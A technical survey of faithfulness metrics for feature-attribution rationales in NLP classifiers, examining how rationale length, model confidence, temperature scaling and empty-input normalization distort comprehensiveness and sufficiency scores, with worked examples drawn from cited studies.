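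Choosing between top-k tokens and contiguous spans can greatly affect a comparison of attribution methods. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) trained FRESH classifiers on rationales from IMDB film reviews. With top-k tokens, Integrated Gradients reached an F1 of 59.7 and scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, reached 87.9. With contiguous spans, the scores were 82.5 and 83.2. The gap fell from 28.2 points to 0.7, probably because spans included useful neighbouring words that Integrated Gradients had ranked too low. These scores are for classifiers trained on rationales, so they don't show that comprehensiveness or sufficiency would change as much.

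*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compares top-k and contiguous rationales using NormComp and NormSuff, which are comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency rescaled by the null difference, so higher is better for both. On Evidence Inference, the best NormComp across attribution methods was 0.80 with top-k and 0.55 with contiguous spans, while the best NormSuff was 0.43 with top-k and 0.85 with spans. Spans may score higher on NormSuff because they read like ordinary text, and lower on NormComp because deleting one can leave the same evidence elsewhere in the abstract.

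Some explanations score pairs of tokens or pairs of spans rather than single tokens. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared all three types in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. In one of their examples, a man plays a guitar in the first sentence and a banjo in the second. The top-scoring piece could be the token "banjo", the token pair "guitar" and "banjo", or the span pair "playing guitar" and "playing banjo". Deleting the top piece would therefore remove one, two or four tokens, depending on the type of explanation.

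Sun and colleagues equalize the number of distinct tokens instead. For each text, they count the tokens in the top k span pairs, then take enough top-ranked tokens or token pairs to match that number. This makes the deletions comparable in size, but the span method then determines the length for the other methods, and a length that suits spans may not suit single tokens.

### Choosing the length for each input

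All the fixed lengths have the same weakness: one text may have a single decisive word and another may have evidence throughout. Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed to choose the length separately for each text, using the classifier's own reaction to deletions:

1. Rank the tokens with an attribution method.
2. Mask the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a maximum of N.
3. After each step, measure how far the classifier's output probabilities have moved from those for the full text.
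4. Keep the rationale that moved them furthest.

They mainly measure movement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the whole set of class probabilities before and after masking. To save time, they tested lengths at intervals of 2% of the text instead of one token at a time. They also tried stopping once further masking made little difference, but on long texts this ended the search too early.

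They ran the procedure with six attribution methods on BERT-type classifiers for four datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), AG News (news topics), MultiRC and Evidence Inference. The maximum was 10% of the text for Evidence Inference and 20% for the others, and the comparison was with rationales of exactly that length. For the best attribution method under top-k selection, the results were:

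| Dataset | Fixed length | Average chosen length | NormComp, fixed | NormComp, chosen | NormSuff, fixed | NormSuff, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 16% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AG News | 20% | 16% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 15% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

There are 48 such comparisons across the six methods and both top-k and contiguous selection. After rounding, NormComp rose in 25, stayed the same in 13 and fell in 10. The gains were mainly on the two datasets with long texts and were larger for contiguous spans. NormSuff fell in 42 of the 48.

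Chrysostomou and Aletras say that their approach spares practitioners from making ad hoc choices, but it still requires choosing a maximum rationale length. When they doubled the maximum, the average top-k rationale grew from 16% to 30% of the text on SST, from 15% to 29% on MultiRC and from 7.5% to 14.7% on Evidence Inference. The maximum therefore seems to determine most of the rationale's length. A higher maximum can help on short texts. For example, in "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed length of 20% left room only for "incredibly", while a maximum of 40% allowed "incredibly dull".

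A more basic objection to the NormComp results is that the procedure searches for the deletion that changes the output most, and comprehensiveness is higher when a deletion changes the output more. In the linear example, with a maximum of three features, the search would pick a and b and raise comprehensiveness from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the ranking of the features would be unchanged.

For one version of the procedure, the objection follows from arithmetic. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested measuring movement by the fall in the predicted class's probability, which is comprehensiveness. NormComp divides this fall by the null difference, which is the same for every rationale of a given text, so the length with the largest fall also has the highest NormComp. If the fixed length is among the candidates, the chosen length can't score lower than the fixed length on any text, however bad the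 attribution method is.

The Jensen–Shannon version lacks this guarantee because it also counts rises in the predicted class's probability and shifts among the other classes. In practice, this made little difference. When the procedure chose both the length and the attribution method for each text, NormComp averaged 0.64 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and within 0.01 of that with the fall in the predicted class's probability.

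A finer search also found shorter rationales that did better on NormComp, the score it was effectively optimizing, and worse on NormSuff. With contiguous spans on Evidence Inference, where the search again chose both length and method, NormComp rose from 0.62 when the search moved in steps of 5% to 0.67 in steps of 2% and 0.70 when it tried every token. NormSuff fell from 0.84 to 0.76 to 0.68.

It is odd, then, that NormComp sometimes fell, especially on SST. The search may have picked some deletions that raised the predicted probability, which count as zero for comprehensiveness. The code may also have left the fixed length out of the search. The paper gives the candidate lengths as "range(1,N)", which in Python stops at N − 1. If the experiments did the same, the longest candidate was one token short of the fixed length, which matters a lot when the maximum is about four.

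NormSuff is a fairer test because the search doesn't target it, but the chosen rationales are also shorter, which tends to hurt sufficiency. A cleaner comparison would use fixed rationales that match the chosen ones in average length, such as 16% instead of 20%. Running the search on random rankings would also help, since any gain in NormComp would then come from the search alone.

The best evidence for the general approach comes from another experiment in the same paper, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras kept the length fixed and used the largest divergence to choose an attribution method for each text. The resulting rationales were significantly more sufficient than those from a single method in 18 of 24 comparisons. Neither a difference in length nor the search criterion guarantees that result, so deletions seem to provide some information about which method to trust on a given text. However,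 with top-k selection, the best single method had a higher NormSuff than this per-text choice on three of the four datasets.

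## How strongly do the scores depend on rationale length?

Both scores penalize a rationale for leaving out evidence but not for including irrelevant words. In the first section, the whole film review scored better as a rationale than "superb" and "loved" did. Carton and colleagues give the whole text as the most extreme example of a rationale full of irrelevant words. In a milder example, adding 20 words that have no effect on the classifier to the two-word rationale leaves the scores at 0.60 and 0.10, although a reader now has to find the two useful words among 22.

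### Why longer rationales usually score better

If we add tokens one at a time, the rationale grows from empty to the whole text. Both scores therefore improve by the full null difference, however badly the tokens are ordered. For the film review, comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.80 and sufficiency falls from 0.80 to 0.

If each token adds a fixed amount to the predicted probability, the scores improve steadily as the rationale gets longer, even if its tokens are chosen at random. If the null difference is D, a random rationale that covers a share s of the text has an average comprehensiveness of s × D and an average sufficiency of (1 − s) × D. For the film review, a random half of the words would get about 0.40 on both scores.

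The scores don't have to improve with every added token. Some tokens count against the prediction, like feature c in the linear example above, and adding one makes both scores worse. A rationale with negative sufficiency must also get worse at some point as it grows, because sufficiency is zero when the rationale is the whole text. Negative sufficiency is not rare. When Kamp and colleagues measured the sufficiency of human rationales on several tasks, ModernBERT, one of their four classifiers, had negative values overall.

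### Scores and diagnosticity at single lengths

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured how NormComp and NormSuff change with rationale length. They tested five attribution methods and a random baseline on four datasets: SST (18 tokens per text on average), AG News (36), MultiRC (305) and Evidence Inference (363). The classifiers were BERT-type models from 2019 or earlier. In this experiment, they scored each rationale length separately instead of averaging over the ERASER grid.

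Both scores tended to rise with rationale length, and higher scores are better. The random baseline followed a similar pattern to the attribution methods, so a rising curve isn't evidence of a good explanation. NormComp on Evidence Inference depended less on length than the other scores did. Zhao and Aletras suggest that deleting the top 2% of tokens, about six words, may already remove everything relevant to the task.

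They then used diagnosticity to check whether the scores could still distinguish attribution methods from random ones. Diagnosticity is the share of cases in which a metric scores an attribution method's explanation above a random explanation of the same input. On SST and AG News, it first rose with rationale length and then fell, and was generally lower for longer rationales. Their explanation is that a long random rationale also contains enough evidence for the prediction, so it is hard to outscore.

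A constructed example shows how this happens. Suppose a 100-token text contains three words, any one of which is enough for the classifier's full confidence, and the null difference is 0.80. A perfect attribution method ranks these three words first. Its sufficiency is 0 at every length, and its comprehensiveness is 0.80 as soon as the rationale has three tokens. The table compares it with random rationales of the same length:

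| Tokens in the rationale | Average sufficiency of random rationales | Perfect method wins on sufficiency | Perfect method wins on comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 97% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 86% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 73% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 51% | 99% |
| 30 | 0.27 | 34% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 12% | 88% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A random rationale ties on sufficiency if it contains any of the three words, which becomes likely even at short lengths, but it needs all three to tie on comprehensiveness. Diagnosticity counts only strict wins, so ties lower it. At 100% of the text, diagnosticity is zero because every method has the same rationale as the random baseline. Diagnosticity can also start low, as in the one-token row, where the perfect method ties with the random one on comprehensiveness because deleting one of three redundant words changes nothing.

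Real attribution methods did much worse than this perfect one. Diagnosticity averaged 0.394 for NormComp and 0.349 for NormSuff over ERASER's five lengths, so the random explanation did at least as well more often than not. In one medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, the tokens that the attribution method DeepLift ranked highest had a NormComp of 0.813, while random tokens had 0.853. DeepLift's top 20% included many repetitions of "aliskiren", "from" and "in", while the random selection was more varied.

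Zhao and Aletras use MultiRC to show why choosing the length with the best scores would be a mistake. Rationales that cover 30% of the text have higher NormComp and NormSuff than those that cover 20%, but diagnosticity is lower at 30%. They conclude that the longer rationales are less trustworthy despite their higher scores.

Diagnosticity measures how well a metric separates explanations at a given length, not how good the rationales are. With top-k selection, the 30% rationale contains the whole 20% rationale, and the additional tokens may well include real evidence. The lower diagnosticity at 30% means the scores there are a weaker test of the attribution method. Diagnosticity also assumes that attribution methods are usually more faithful than random scores, which nobody can check directly because the true explanations are unknown.

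Zhao and Aletras recommend evaluating importance scores over all tokens and treating the length of the rationale shown to users as a practical matter of presentation. Their metrics use soft masking to cover all tokens, so they don't require a rationale length.

### Removing tokens from human rationales

An attribution method can produce rationales of any length, but a human annotator usually marks just one set of words. Carton and colleagues developed fidelity curves to test whether that set contains unnecessary words. They move a random share of the human rationale's tokens back to the rest of the text, increasing the share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They repeat each step several times and plot the average NormSuff and NormComp.

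Sufficiency drops slowly if the remaining tokens can still support the prediction. Comprehensiveness drops quickly if the tokens that moved back are enough to restore it. Carton and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

| Pattern | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Fast drop | Fast drop | Few unnecessary tokens |
| Redundancy | Slow drop | Fast drop | Several tokens carry the same evidence |
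| Irrelevance | Slow drop | Slow drop | Many tokens carry no evidence |
| Dependency | Fast drop | Slow drop | Tokens work only in combination |

The curves were plotted for a RoBERTa classifier on six datasets. Film reviews, SST and WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments, some with personal attacks) showed redundancy. This makes sense for a long review, which may repeat the same opinion many times. E-SNLI and MultiRC mostly showed dependency. This makes sense for MultiRC, where a reader has to combine the two to four sentences of a rationale to answer the question.

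For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, both scores dropped quickly. The paper's text labels this pattern "irrelevance", but its table of patterns defines two fast drops as "brevity". The label in the text is probably a mistake, because the same paragraph says that FEVER's fast drop in sufficiency implies fewer irrelevant or redundant tokens.

No dataset showed two slow drops, and there is a reason to doubt that fidelity curves can detect irrelevant words at all. Consider four rationales of four tokens each, in a text where the other words have no effect. Both scores start at 1, and we move two random tokens back to the text:

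| How the four tokens work | Average NormSuff | Average NormComp |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| All four are necessary | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds a quarter of the effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One has the whole effect, three are irrelevant | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curves identify redundancy and dependency correctly. But the curves for the last two rationales look the same, although one rationale has no irrelevant words and the other has three. Moving half of the tokens gives the decisive word a 50% chance of moving, whether the rationale contains three irrelevant words or 300. Irrelevant words slow the drop for each token removed, but the curves plot the share of tokens removed, which cancels this effect. Plotting the number of tokens instead would make the effect of irrelevant words visible.

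The surrounding text can also produce a misleading pattern. If it contains evidence, returning a few tokens may be enough to restore the prediction, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. Carton and colleagues didn't expect FEVER's rationales to cover all the relevant evidence, so its fast drop may partly reflect evidence the annotators left unmarked. "Fast" and "slow" also have no numerical definition, so the labels depend on a visual comparison of the six curves.

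### Comparing rationales of unequal length

Longer rationales usually score better, so it is hard to interpret a better score for a longer rationale. The extra words may contain evidence that the shorter rationale missed, or they may only bring the rationale closer to the whole text. If the shorter rationale scores better, the difference in length is much less of a problem.

For example, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compares two ways of extracting rationales from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the words supporting the prediction and hides the rest. ISR, a procedure by Chrysostomou and Aletras, chooses a rationale length for each input, and Namazov and colleagues adapted it to extract several contiguous spans. MaRC scored 0.61 on NormSuff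 and 0.78 on NormComp, while ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62.

Namazov and colleagues didn't control the length of each method's rationales, and they warn that this could affect these scores. But their statistics suggest that length doesn't explain MaRC's lead. MaRC extracted an average of 29.42 rationales per document with 17.63 tokens each, or about 519 tokens. ISR extracted 45.36 with 12.57 tokens each, or about 570. MaRC therefore did better on both scores with fewer tokens on average.

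To control for length, they also removed the same share of tokens for every method, retrained the classifier and measured how much its performance dropped. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, reversing the earlier ranking. The retraining or the switch to removing individually ranked tokens seems a likelier cause of the reversal than the equal lengths, since MaRC's rationales were already the shorter ones.

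#### Equal lengths

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of tokens on each text. Matching only the average number isn't enough, because each additional token usually adds less to comprehensiveness. Method A from the second section has falls of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.52 at 10, 20 and 30 tokens. If two texts both have this curve, a 20-token rationale for each gives an average of 0.50. A 10-token rationale for one and a 30-token rationale for the other gives 0.485, even though the ranking and the average length are the same.

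Sun and colleagues compare tokens, token pairs and span pairs using the same number of distinct tokens for each text, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same approach. The types of explanation still differed. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other 5, while span pairs had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12. These differences can't come from the number of tokens, though they may come from the more coherent text that spans leave behind. The random baseline is less well matched because it uses the dataset's average number of tokens instead of each text's own number.

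Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how misleading sufficiency rankings can be when methods aren't matched on rationale length. They used soft masking, in which an attribution method with higher scores keeps more words. On IMDB film reviews with a Llama 3.1 model, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while six of the seven other methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores came second of eight on the soft version of sufficiency. When they rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, random scores came last of nine.

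Comparing rationales of equal length removes one source of unfairness, but evaluators must still choose the length. The explanation's use can determine it in credit decisions, but not in film-review classification. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which list the principal reasons for the decision. One bank's proposed procedure compares only lists of a fixed length, so a test at that length would match what the applicant receives.

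#### Whole curves

Researchers can plot the scores at many lengths instead of choosing one. If one method's curve is better at every plotted length, that method ranks higher whichever length is used. If the curves cross, the plot shows the lengths at which the ranking changes.

Huang and Chan calculated their scores at 19 retention rates, from 5% to 95% of the words. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when they kept between 50% and 65% of the words. In Zhao and Aletras's results, by contrast, longer rationales generally made the random baseline harder to beat. Huang and Chan can't tell whether Llama needs more context for the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. A single score at 10% or 20% would have missed the range where the methods did best.

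Whole curves take more computing time and require a ranking. A human rationale, or a set of spans from a method that outputs only its final selection, gives only one point on a curve. The fairest way to compare it with a ranked method is to cut the ranked method's output to the same length on each text.

#### A cost per token

The third remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. MaRC includes one in its search for a rationale, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists compactness as a criterion alongside sufficiency. Namazov and colleagues present the penalty as a constant times the square of the average mask value. For an all-or-nothing mask, that average is the share of the text kept, so doubling the rationale's length quadruples the penalty.

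Applying different penalties to method A's comprehensiveness shows how much depends on the price:

| Tokens | Fall | Minus 0.01 per token | Minus 0.002 per token | Minus the squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.45 | **0.35** | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | **0.46** |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.80 | −0.20 | **0.60** | −0.20 |

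The best-scoring length is 10, 20 or 100 tokens, depending on the penalty. At 0.002 per token, the whole text scores best again. MaRC's setting doesn't show which penalty to use here, because MaRC adds its penalty to log-likelihoods instead of differences in probability.

Two rationales of different lengths can be compared without choosing a per-token penalty in advance, by calculating the penalty at which they tie. Suppose one rationale has 10 tokens and a comprehensiveness of 0.45, and another has 50 tokens and 0.55. The longer one gains 0.10 for 40 more tokens, so it is better only if the penalty is below 0.0025 per token. Readers can then decide whether that penalty is reasonable for their purpose. If the shorter rationale has the higher score, it is better whatever the penalty.

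Some researchers report conciseness separately, which avoids subtracting an arbitrary length penalty from the faithfulness scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which evaluates hate-speech classifiers in English and Portuguese, uses entropy and the Gini index to measure how concentrated the importance scores are on a few tokens. But neither measure describes the rationale that the test deletes. If a method puts nearly all the importance on two words, it scores as very concise, even though a test at 50% of the text still deletes half the words.

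## How does the model's confidence limit the scores?

If a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.60, no deletion can lower that probability by more than 0.60, however important the deleted words were. The classifier's confidence on the full text therefore limits both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for any rationale. Two classifiers that make the same predictions can differ in confidence, and so in these limits.

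### The range of possible scores

Let c be the probability of the predicted class on the full text. On any altered text, the probability of that class lies between 0 and 1. Comprehensiveness is c minus such a probability, so

c − 1 ≤ comprehensiveness ≤ c

The sufficiency fall is also c minus a probability on an altered text, so it too ranges from c − 1 to c. Lower sufficiency is better, so the best possible value is c − 1. Hsia and colleagues negate sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, which changes its range to −c to 1 − c.

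| Confidence c | Comprehensiveness | Negated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.70 to 0.30 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 to 0.90 | −0.90 to 0.10 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 to 0.99 | −0.99 to 0.01 |

The table starts at 0.50 because the predicted class has the highest probability, which is at least 0.50 when there are two classes.

Comprehensiveness increases as removing the rationale lowers the probability, so a confident classifier can reach a higher score because its probability has further to fall. Negated sufficiency is positive only when the rationale alone raises the probability above its original value, c. A confident classifier leaves little room for such an increase, while an unsure one leaves more.

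If we add comprehensiveness and negated sufficiency, c cancels:

[p(r) − c] + [c − p(x∖r)] = p(r) − p(x∖r)

The sum is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. For the film review in the first section, it is −0.10 + 0.60 = 0.50. Hsia and colleagues report this sum next to the separate scores. The opposite effects of c cancel out in the sum, but it still depends on how confident the classifier is on the two altered texts.

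The reversed sufficiency that Carton and colleagues use can't fall below 1 − c, where c is the model's confidence. The worst possible rationale therefore scores 0.45 when the confidence is 0.55, but 0.01 when it is 0.99. An unsure classifier gives every rationale, even an empty one, at least a moderate reversed sufficiency.

These limits also apply to averages, so mean comprehensiveness over a dataset can't exceed the classifier's mean confidence. Edin and colleagues found that the scores reachable by removing tokens from the input in some order may cover a much narrower range than these limits allow.

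### Changing the temperature

A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.50.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, the temperature. It is usually used to calibrate a classifier, which means making its probabilities match how often it is right. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted labels stay the same for both full and altered texts.

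Suppose a two-class classifier has log-odds of 6 for its prediction on the full text, 2 after the deletion of the rationale and 4 on the rationale alone:

| Temperature | Full text | Without rationale | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.222 | 0.072 |
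| 4 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.195 | 0.087 |
| 8 | 0.679 | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.117 | 0.057 |

Dividing the log-odds by 4 doesn't change the rationale or the predictions, but it raises both scores. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.117 to 0.195, which on its own would suggest a better explanation. Sufficiency rises from 0.016 to 0.087, which on its own would suggest a worse one.

Comprehensiveness doesn't keep rising with temperature, and at a temperature of 8 it is back at 0.117. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. At a temperature of 1, much of the drop in log-odds from 6 to 2 happens on the flat part, where probability barely changes. A higher temperature moves both values towards the steep part, but it also brings them closer together, and eventually the second effect outweighs the first. Lower confidence can therefore raise comprehensiveness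 even while it lowers the ceiling.

Current language models also differ in how overconfident they are. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved logits of two models that had answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of Gemma-31B, which suggests that its original probabilities were too extreme. Qwen2.5-72B's calibration changed less. Part of any gap in comprehensiveness scores between these two models could therefore come from Gemma's overconfidence.

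Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested how temperature affects explanations of image classifiers. They blurred the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, tracked the probability of the predicted class, and measured the area under that curve, where smaller is better. For the explanation method Meaningful Perturbation, the area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the classifier. They conclude that calibration makes explanations more faithful.

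This may well be right for Meaningful Perturbation, which uses the classifier's probabilities to search for important pixels and so produces a different explanation at each temperature. But the temperature also changes the score of a fixed explanation. Scafarto and colleagues divided each curve by its starting probability to make the comparison fair, but dividing doesn't remove this effect. In the example above, the deletion leaves 88% of the original probability at a temperature of 1 and 76% at a temperature of 4. Scafarto and colleagues point out that random explanations had similar curves before and after calibration, which is some reassurance, though deletions of important pixels could still respond differently.

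### Probability or log-odds?

The score can instead measure the fall in log-odds, which don't level off as probabilities do near 0 and 1. In the example, the fall is 4 at a temperature of 1 and 1 at a temperature of 4. The score still depends on the temperature, but for a two-class classifier all falls shrink by the same factor, so the order of attribution methods can't change.

Using probabilities can change the order of the methods once the score is averaged over several texts. Suppose two texts both have log-odds of 6. Deleting method X's rationales lowers one text to −2 and leaves the other at 6, while deleting method Y's rationales lowers both to 1.

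| Measure | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in log-odds, temperature 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average fall in probability, temperature 1 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Average fall in probability, temperature 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Method X initially does better on probability because the probability for one of its texts falls through the steep middle of the curve to 0.12, while it falls only to 0.73 for both of method Y's texts. At a temperature of 4, method Y does better. This reversal can't happen for a single text and one rationale length, because lower log-odds always mean a lower probability.

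The way language models produce their output is another argument for log-odds. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) shows that for a choice between two answer tokens, the log-odds are a linear function of the model's final internal representation, while the log-probabilities aren't. The same shift in that representation therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount whether the model was sure or unsure. Probabilities can change very little even when the shift is large. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a prediction goes from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22.

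Researchers face the same choice in activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal computation and measures the effect on the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by the difference between logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a layer of GPT-2 where a modest rise in logit difference corresponded to a jump in probability.

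*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends probabilities, which have a fixed scale, partly because different models often have logits of different sizes. A shared scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make two models' falls comparable, as the temperature example shows, but it does prevent a few texts from dominating an average. In log-odds, a fall from 99.9999% to 99% is over four times as large as a fall from 90% to 50%, though most people who rely on the classifier would care more about the second.

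With three or more classes, changing the temperature no longer multiplies the log-odds of the predicted class by a constant. The difference between two classes' logits still scales by a constant, but using it requires choosing which competing class to compare with the predicted one.

Some papers on explanations report a score called "log-odds" alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, including *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025). The name is misleading because their formula, the logarithm of p(altered text)/p(full text), uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. In the temperature example, this score is −0.12 for the deletion, while the log-odds change by −4. The score has the same problem as probability when the classifier is nearly certain.

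### The same rationales on different classifiers

Experiments by Carton and colleagues (2020) show how much the scores depend on the classifier. The experiments used human rationales, so every classifier had the same words deleted or kept. The classifiers were logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa, which was the most accurate on all six datasets.

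On five of the six datasets, the human rationales had lower (worse) reversed sufficiency with RoBERTa, the better classifier, than with logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness, however, was between 0.3 and 0.5 with RoBERTa and very low with the two simpler classifiers.

Differences in confidence could produce both patterns. On SST, the logistic regression often assigned its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. If that probability also stays between 0.3 and 0.7 on altered texts, it can fall by at most 0.4, so comprehensiveness is at most 0.4 and reversed sufficiency is at least 0.6. RoBERTa's probabilities can move much further. But the classifiers may also rely on different words, and the raw scores aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

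The scores also changed while a single classifier was training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating over the next few passes, most visibly for sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different points in training. Carton and colleagues describe most of the fluctuations as modest but large enough to determine the result of a close comparison between models or explanation methods. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so further training can change the probabilities without changing accuracy.

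More recent language models show similar instability. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and recomputed LIME explanations after each removal. For Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, the results included:

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
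| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |

Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the scores change partly because the model's confidence falls, which tends to lower both scores. Falling confidence can't be the main reason for the odd result with one layer removed, because sufficiency rose. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, in which c largely cancels, fell from 0.257 to −0.261. This means the rationale alone supported the prediction less than the leftover text did, so LIME's ranking probably got worse.

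Confidence more plausibly explains one of their results with Qwen-3 8B on TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Removing four layers barely changed accuracy, from 0.656 to 0.650. But comprehensiveness improved from 0.228 to 0.300 while sufficiency worsened from 0.230 to 0.408, as in the temperature example. This is only suggestive, because pruning changes more than the model's confidence.

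### Changing confidence only on altered texts

Both scores use the classifier's output on texts with missing words, which it may never encounter in ordinary use. In 2023, Hsia and colleagues used this to change a BERT classifier's scores without changing its predictions or explanations for full texts. They added a wrapper that changed the classifier's confidence only when the input looked like a rationale or the text left after deleting one, and sent full texts to the original classifier.

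On ERASER's film reviews, the wrapper raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 but hardly changed its negated sufficiency, which went from −0.11 to −0.09. It also raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it. On BoolQ, the sum of LIME's two scores reached 1.00, the highest possible value.

The sufficiency result for film reviews is puzzling because Hsia and colleagues also report that the wrapper raised average confidence on rationales to 100%, which would require negated sufficiency to be zero or higher. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comprehensiveness result.

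Comprehensiveness correctly measures the wrapped classifier's loss of confidence when the rationale is deleted, but that loss occurs because the wrapper detects the deletion, whether or not the deleted words were evidence for the prediction. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the classifier used the rationale to reach its prediction on the full text. The problem is most serious when people compare classifiers or train them to score well. It matters less when they compare attribution methods on one ordinary classifier that nobody has tuned for the test.

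Such changes can also be made in good faith. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, wanted to correct classifiers that make strange predictions when parts of the input are missing, such as calling a brain scan healthy after irrelevant areas are masked. Without changing the classifier, they trained a small linear correction to its logits so that predictions on masked inputs would match those on the full input. This improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans, and it didn't reduce accuracy in their tests.

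Some of that improvement follows almost directly from the training goal, because a correction that restores the original prediction on masked inputs also reduces the drop measured by sufficiency. The correction would probably reduce comprehensiveness too, since more deletions would leave the prediction unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues treat a weaker reaction to missing features as robustness, but it lowers the comprehensiveness score, which is interpreted as a sign of a worse explanation.

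Normalization doesn't solve the wrapper problem. If a wrapper lowered the film review's probability to zero whenever the rationale was missing, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to its ceiling of 0.90. Dividing that by the null difference of 0.80 would give more than 1, which Carton and colleagues' formula clips to a perfect 1. Comparing the score with the best and worst token orderings wouldn't reliably help either, because those limits also come from the wrapped classifier's output on altered texts.

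Normalization doesn't fully correct for temperature either when the scores are computed from probabilities. In the temperature example, if the log-odds on the empty input are −2, normalized comprehensiveness is 0.13 at a temperature of 1 and 0.44 at a temperature of 4. With log-odds in place of probabilities, the same ratio is 0.50 at both temperatures. The training results are consistent with this, since the scores that Carton and colleagues tracked from one pass to the next fluctuated even though they were already normalized.

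## What does normalizing by the empty-input prediction correct?

Some classifiers favour one class even when the input is empty, which can give an uninformative rationale a very good sufficiency score. Carton and colleagues give an example from WikiAttack, a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. A friendly comment that ends "have a good one" contains no attack, so its human rationale is empty. The classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so deleting the whole comment lowered the probability of that prediction by only 0.029. The empty rationale therefore had a reversed sufficiency of 0.971 out of 1, although its comprehensiveness was 0.

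Carton and colleagues normalize both scores by expressing them as shares of the change in prediction between an empty input and the whole text.

### The null difference

Write p(∅) for the probability of the predicted class on the empty input. The null difference is:

D = max(0, p(x) − p(∅))

For the film review in the first section, D is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Carton and colleagues then rescale both scores:

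NormSuff = [S(r) − S(∅)] / [1 − S(∅)]

NormComp = C(r) / C(x)

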